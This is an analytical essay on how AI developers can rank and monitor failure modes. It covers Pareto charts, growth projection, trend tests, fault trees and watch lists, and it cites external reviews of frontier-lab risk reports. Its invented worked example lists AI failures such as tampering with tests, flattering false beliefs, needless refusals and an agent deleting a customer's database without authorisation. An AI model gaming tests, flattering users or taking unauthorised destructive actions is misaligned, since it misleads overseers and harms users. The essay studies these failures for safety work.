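In a fast-moving field, a low risk estimate is weak reassurance if it depends on models' limited capability. Each more capable model removes some of that protection, so an assessment that is correct in July may be wrong by winter.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is supposed to give people time to act, and it can't do that if they are still debating months later whether it has been crossed.

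Outside review is also new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was a pilot and covered four weeks. A single report like this can't show whether a problem is growing, but a second one using the same methods could.

### Thresholds compared with counts

Thresholds can catch a severe risk that has never occurred, but they give a developer little information about its size. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability tests show what a model can do, but not how likely harm is or how bad it would be. The results therefore can't show which of two dangers is worse, or where a developer should spend its testing budget. OpenAI does not rank its three Tracked Categories by priority.

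Suppose a developer faces one severe risk and 100 moderate failure modes. The severe risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. Each moderate failure mode causes $5 million of damage a year.

| | Expected harm per year | On a chart of recorded harm | On a list of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe risk | $200 million | No | Yes |
| 100 moderate failures | $500 million | Yes | No |

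A developer that relied only on the chart would ignore the severe risk until the disaster happened, but relying only on the list would mean ignoring most of the expected harm. The right order depends on the probability of disaster, which neither the chart nor the list includes. If that probability were 1 in 100, the expected harm from the severe risk would be $2 billion a year, four times the total for the moderate failures.

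Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that tries to estimate the expected harm from an attack. An analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that every step succeeds and by the resulting damage. The result is essentially the harm rate, calculated from a scenario. The analyst then asks experts how AI changes each figure. With 1,000 attempts a year, a one-in-a-million chance of success and $200 billion of damage, the expected harm is the $200 million in the table. If AI doubled the attempts and made each ten times as likely to succeed, the expected harm would rise to $4 billion.

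The method can show which step of an attack matters most and track growth in each factor, but its totals deserve much less trust. Most such models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, and a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to know how often attacks would succeed without it. OpenAI uses 2021 tools as a fixed baseline, but testing what people could have done with those tools alone gets harder each year.

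The EU code calls for companies to do "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it should mean.

### Whether the list should be short

The best reason for a short list is that a company can make much stronger promises about three dangers than about hundreds. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches a Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It could hardly promise to halt development every time a model invents a citation. OpenAI says it set a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

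Work on severe risks also needs some protection from competition for resources. These risks have not yet harmed anyone and generate no complaints, so a team working on them would lose out to the team working on refusals if it had to justify its work by quarterly figures.

Setting thresholds in advance should also make it harder for a company to talk itself into a release. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

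The main argument against a short list is that nobody can list every danger in advance. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the framework's second version, says that the first version had a separate category for "unknown unknowns", while the second adds new dangers once they become known. The critique predicts that this will delay action until too late, and argues that a list of specific dangers is unlikely to keep a model under control if it is more intelligent than the people who wrote the list.

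The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this argument. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so a longer list would not have helped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Better use of the minor events in May and June would probably have helped more than adding a fourth category.

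The "measurable" test is harder to defend. It is reasonable not to set a numerical threshold for something nobody can measure, but a danger isn't smaller because it is hard to measure. The critique seems right that OpenAI could track such dangers by judgement for now, and treat a model as High if it suspects the model has reached that level. OpenAI already does something similar when a test is inconclusive. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

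A short list is probably the right tool for deciding when to stop training or hold back a release, but a poor one for dividing up the rest of a safety team's time. A developer could give each purpose its own staff and budget. Even then, some problems would be left out. For example, a failure that is moderate and reversible but doubles every two months starts too small for the Pareto chart and may never qualify for the short list.

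## A ranking that allows for growth

A team can catch a moderate failure that doubles every two months without giving up Pareto analysis. It has to rank failures by the harm they will be doing when a repair could be ready, and keep counting the ones that are still too small to repair. This takes six steps:

1. Calculate the harm rate of each failure mode.
2. Set a limit on severity. If one occurrence of a failure mode does more harm than the limit, review that mode separately, however rare it is.
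3. Project the harm rate of every other mode to the end of its lead time, and rank the modes by the result.
4. Start repairs from the top of that ranking, allowing for how long each one takes.
5. Put the modes that are too small to repair on a watch list, and decide in advance what count will trigger work on each.
6. Reserve some staff time for the watch list.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are established practice. Engineers commonly define risk as probability times severity, and car makers used to examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. Step 5 is partly established, since the Safety and Reliability Society recommends regular reviews to find new failures. The projection, the triggers and the reserved time are suggestions based on the arithmetic of crossing times, and unlike the other steps, they don't have decades of use behind them.

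The projection stops at the end of the lead time because a repair prevents no harm until it is in use. If the repair takes two quarters, the harm during those two quarters will happen even if the team starts today.

### Six failures in three orders

Suppose a company counts six failure modes in its AI products. The figures are invented, and one unit of harm is what one typical wrong fact causes. Usage has been steady, every repair takes two quarters, and the severity limit is 1,000 units per case.

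| Failure mode | Cases last quarter | Cases this quarter | Harm per case | Harm now | Harm two quarters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 5,000 | 4,800 | 1 | 4,800 | 4,424 |
| Needless refusals | 2,600 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1,250 | 1,156 |
| Ignored instructions | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,820 |
| Flattery of false beliefs | 150 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Tampering with tests | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 10,800 |
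| Unauthorised actions | 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Separate review |

The last column assumes that each mode keeps growing or shrinking at the same pace:

projected harm = harm now × (this quarter's cases ÷ last quarter's cases)^(lead time in quarters)

Tampering tripled, so its projected harm is 1,200 × 3², or 10,800. The three ways of ranking give quite different orders.

| Rank | By count | By harm now | By harm two quarters on |
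|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong facts | Unauthorised actions | Flattery |
| 2 | Needless refusals | Wrong facts | Tampering |
| 3 | Ignored instructions | Flattery | Wrong facts |
| 4 | Flattery | Ignored instructions | Ignored instructions |
| 5 | Tampering | Needless refusals | Needless refusals |
| 6 | Unauthorised actions | Tampering | |

The three most common modes make up 96% of cases, so an ordinary Pareto chart would leave out flattery and tampering. Weighting by severity moves flattery up to third but puts tampering last. Tampering becomes a priority only in the projection, where it ranks second of five.

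We can't calculate a growth rate for unauthorised actions because there were none last quarter. Their present harm is almost as uncertain, since one case in a quarter is compatible with a long-run average anywhere between one in ten years and more than five a quarter. If the action had happened a week later, this failure mode might have ranked last instead of first. The separate review should therefore examine how the action happened and what could have made it worse, without trying to rank it.

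The team also can't tell from two counts whether growth is exponential. If flattery and tampering each grew by a fixed number of cases per quarter instead, flattery would reach 6,000 units and tampering 2,800. Wrong facts would be at about 4,400 either way, so flattery would still come first, but tampering would drop to third. The team should probably start on flattery now and use a stopgap for tampering while it waits for another count.

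A shorter lead time can lower a mode's rank, even though quick repairs are usually attractive. The projection measures how urgently work has to start, and a quick repair can wait longer. If the team could stop tampering in one quarter, its projection would end at 3,600 units, below the one for wrong facts. When one team has to do all the work, step 4 corrects for this. Tampering would then score 3,600 units per quarter of work, compared with 2,212 for wrong facts.

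### Plotting frequency and severity together

Mining engineers already use a chart that shows growth of this kind. Knights (2001), in *Rethinking Pareto analysis*, replaced the bars with points on a *logarithmic scatterplot*, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same amount. The horizontal axis shows how many times a machine fault occurred, and the vertical axis shows the average time to repair it. Total downtime is the product of the two, so

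log(downtime) = log(number of failures) + log(average repair time)

Faults with the same total downtime therefore lie on the same straight diagonal line. Faults on lines further to the upper right caused more downtime, so the Pareto ranking is still visible.

*Downtime Priorities, Jack-Knife Diagrams and the Business Cycle* (Knights, 2004) gives a worked example from a Chilean copper mine, where 13 electric shovels had 270 electrical failures in 17 categories in one month. Damaged feeder cables caused 785 minutes of downtime and overheating motors caused 745, so their bars on a Pareto chart are almost the same height. But the cables failed 15 times, for an average of 52 minutes, while the motors overheated 36 times, for an average of 21 minutes. Knights calls faults with long repairs *acute* and frequent faults *chronic*. Changing how operators use the shovels might reduce overheating, but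 it would do little for the cables.

Limits at the average repair time (28.9 minutes) and the average number of failures per category (15.9) divide the plot into quadrants. An AI team can do the same with harm per case instead of repair time. In the table of six modes, wrong facts, refusals and ignored instructions would be chronic, and the other three acute.

Knights notes that Pareto charts make it hard to compare periods because the bars change places. On a scatterplot, the team can draw an arrow from last quarter's point to this quarter's. If severity stays the same, the arrow's length depends only on the growth ratio, so a rise from 20 to 60 looks as large as one from 2,000 to 6,000. On a bar chart that also shows 4,800 cases of wrong facts, an extra 40 cases of tampering would hardly be visible. To project two quarters ahead, the team extends the arrow by twice its length and checks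 which diagonals it crosses.

Knights followed one shovel in this way from 1997 to 1999. Over that time, faults in its lubrication system stopped being chronic. Faults in the swing system, which turns the shovel, started out acute and were also chronic by 1999.

The quadrants are somewhat arbitrary. Seecharan, Labib and Jardine, in *Maintenance Strategies*, sorted the same month of shovel data with a nine-cell grid. The grid put over-current faults among those that engineers could leave until breakdown, while Knights's limits classed them as acute. Seecharan and colleagues see an advantage in the scatterplot because it shows how close a fault is to a limit and which region it might enter next. Averages also make awkward limits for a watch list, since a growing failure raises the average it has to exceed. Knights allows fixed limits set by company policy, which seem better for spotting growth.

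The plot doesn't cover the worst failures. Knights assumes that engineers have already used another method to deal with hazardous faults and faults that operators can't see. Step 2 of the procedure does the same for severe AI failures.

### Telling growth from chance

An arrow between two small counts may reflect chance alone. Suppose a failure mode rises from 4 cases in one quarter to 11 in the next, while usage stays the same. If the true rate had not changed, each of the 15 cases would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 11 falling in the second quarter would then be 1,941 in 32,768, or about 6%. Statisticians call this a one-sided *p-value*. Although the count almost tripled, the increase just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

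The rise in tampering from 20 to 60 is much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.0001 if the cases are independent. But the 95% range for the growth ratio is wide, from about 1.8 to 5, which puts the projected harm between 3,900 and 29,700 units. At the low end, tampering would rank third instead of second.

Ignored instructions also pass the test, with a p-value of about 4%, although they rose by only 7%. With large counts, even slow growth is easy to detect. After using the test to decide whether a rise is real, the team should use the projection to decide whether it matters.

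These calculations can greatly overstate the certainty of a rise when cases come in batches. One customer with a broken test suite might cause ten cases of tampering in an afternoon. If every batch had ten cases, the rise from 20 to 60 would be a rise from two batches to six, which has a 14% chance of happening by luck.

Pan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in California's records of driverless car tests, in which companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's rate of these events per mile fell by about 2% a month between December 2017 and November 2019. The decline was 1.9 times the standard error (a measure of chance variation) if the events were independent, but only 1.3 times after allowing for their extra variability. They concluded that the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. An AI team should be equally careful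 about announcing that a problem has grown.

Comparing two totals also ignores the dates of the failures. The *Laplace trend test* uses them. Tsang (2012), in *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis*, gives the formula for N failures during a period of length T:

U = √(12N) × [(average time of the failures ÷ T) − 0.5]

If the rate is constant, the average failure time is near the middle of the period and U is near zero. If failures are becoming more frequent, they cluster towards the end and U is positive. A constant rate would produce a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The test works best when the rate rises exponentially, as it does when a failure's frequency doubles at regular intervals.

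Suppose the 15 cases occurred over 180 days, on days 20, 45, 66, 84, 97, 108, 119, 127, 136, 144, 151, 158, 165, 171 and 176. Four fall in the first half and 11 in the second. The average is day 117.8, so U is √180 × (0.654 − 0.5), or about 2.1. This meets the 5% standard, which the comparison of the two totals did not. If the last 11 cases had instead come in a burst around day 100, the totals would be the same, but U would be about −0.2, which does not indicate a continuing rise.

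The Laplace test assumes that failures occur independently and that usage is constant. A team whose traffic is growing should measure time in conversations instead of days, or it will mistake the extra failures that come with new users for a decline in the product. Tsang describes a variant for cases where the gaps between failures are more irregular than chance would produce, which divides U by a measure of that irregularity.

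Tests reveal little when there are only a handful of cases. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a system that needed five repairs, after gaps of 22, 36, 13, 85 and 69. The gaps seem to be getting longer, and the later gap is the longer one in seven of the ten possible pairs, but even weak evidence of improvement, at the 90% level, would require nine. NIST adds that this doesn't disprove an improvement. Similarly, a failure mode being considered for a watch list may be growing even if it hasn't passed a test for growth.

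Testing many modes at once creates the opposite problem. If a team watches 50 failure modes and none is growing, a 5% standard will produce an average of two or three false alarms per review, or somewhat fewer if the counts are very small. The chance of at least one is about 92%. The team could keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.1% for each mode. But a mode that started at 4 cases would then have to reach 20 to be noticed, instead of 12. If it doubled every quarter, getting from 12 to 20 would take almost ten weeks.

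It is probably better to keep the looser standard and make the first response quick. After an alarm, someone should read the new cases, check whether they came from one customer, and count again soon. If the team starts a repair only after a second, independent comparison also passes, it will start one by mistake in about one review in eight.

### What a fault tree adds

The single unauthorised action provides too few cases for any of these tests. The Safety and Reliability Society suggests combining Pareto analysis with other tools, including FMEA and *fault tree analysis*. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a fault tree starts from one outcome to avoid, called the *top event*, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The analyst then lists the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of causes that produce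 the top event, and uses them to set priorities.

Suppose the unauthorised action was an agent deleting a customer's database. This requires three things:

- The agent tries to delete something outside its task.
- It has permission to delete it.
- Nobody stops it, because the software doesn't ask for confirmation or because the user approves without reading.

The tree has two minimal cut sets, one for each way the agent can go unstopped. The attempt and the permission belong to both, so removing either would prevent the loss. Adding a confirmation step would close only one route. Excessive permission does no harm by itself, so it would never appear on a chart of failures. It could also appear in the fault trees of several other severe failures, which would be another reason to fix it first.

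A tree also identifies events the team can count. Suppose agents make 200 such attempts a quarter, 5% of them with permission, and 10% of those go unstopped. The team then loses one database a quarter (200 × 0.05 × 0.1). If the attempts double and the share with permission also doubles, losses rise fourfold, to 20,000 units of harm a quarter. An AND gate multiplies the growth of its inputs, so a severe failure can grow much faster than any of its causes. The team could learn little from a rise in losses from one to two, but a rise in attempts from 200 to 400 would be unmistakable. The attempts and the permissions therefore belong on the watch list.

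The multiplication assumes that the causes are independent, which may be too optimistic, because a customer who grants an agent broad permissions may also be more likely to approve everything without reading it. A fault tree also can't be built for a failure that nobody has imagined, since it starts with that failure as its top event.

### Setting the triggers

A watch list without triggers can easily become a list of known problems that nobody fixes. (OpenAI's Research Categories resemble a watch list for dangerous capabilities.) A team can set a trigger before it knows how fast a failure mode is growing by assuming a fast but plausible growth rate.

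Suppose the company assumes that harm could double every quarter. Its reviews are a quarter apart and repairs take two quarters, so harm could grow eightfold between the trigger and a finished repair. To keep every mode below the 4,800 units of harm from wrong facts, the trigger has to be 600 units a quarter, which is 60 cases of flattery or 30 of tampering. Flattery passed its trigger last quarter, when it ranked fourth by count and did less than a third as much harm as wrong facts. Tampering passed its trigger this quarter.

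The trigger depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If harm could triple every quarter, the trigger for tampering would be only nine cases, which could easily occur by chance. The team might accept such a low trigger for a failure that takes a year to repair, but not for one that takes a week.

Counting only the failure modes already on the list misses new kinds of failure. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool for finding unfamiliar misbehaviour by AI agents without categories chosen in advance. It compares groups of agents and picks out behaviours that are unusually common in one group for a person to examine. A team could use it to compare a new model with the previous one, then add any new failures it finds to the list. Because the tool relies on differences between groups, it would not flag misbehaviour that was equally common in both models.

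### What watching costs

Pan and colleagues advise teams to choose a monitoring method by weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of detecting a problem late. For the invented company, suppose a unit of harm is valued at $10 and a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000. Counting each mode takes half a day a quarter, so 50 modes take 25 days. Two or three false alarms, at two days each, add about five more. The watch list costs about $30,000 a quarter, or roughly half of one engineer's time.

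If tampering keeps growing, each quarter's delay in repairing it costs at least 10,800 units, or $108,000. The watch list costs $120,000 a year, so to pay for itself it has to bring slightly more than one such repair forward by a quarter each year. That case is hard to make if only one small failure in fifty ever grows. The list also saves this money only if the team wouldn't have noticed the growth without it.

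The team can make the list easier to justify by leaving out failures that it could repair within a week or two, because an ordinary review will catch most of those in time. If 20 modes remain, the team would spend ten days a quarter counting them and two days following up an average of one false alarm, which would cost $12,000 in total. One early repair every two years would then justify that cost. Automatic counting would lower it further, at least for failures that a program can recognise.

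Harm per case also affects what belongs on the list. Attempts to delete files without permission are worth counting even if they rarely succeed, because a single success could do more harm than all the other failures on the list combined.

The team has to reserve enough time to act on an alarm as well as to count failures. Twelve days would cover the counting and the false alarms, but the warning will be of little use if every engineer is busy when flattery reaches its trigger. A team of five might set aside a tenth of its time, about 30 working days a quarter. In a quarter without alarms, it could use the remaining 18 or so days to build tests for the failures with the longest lead times, which would make them quicker to repair later.
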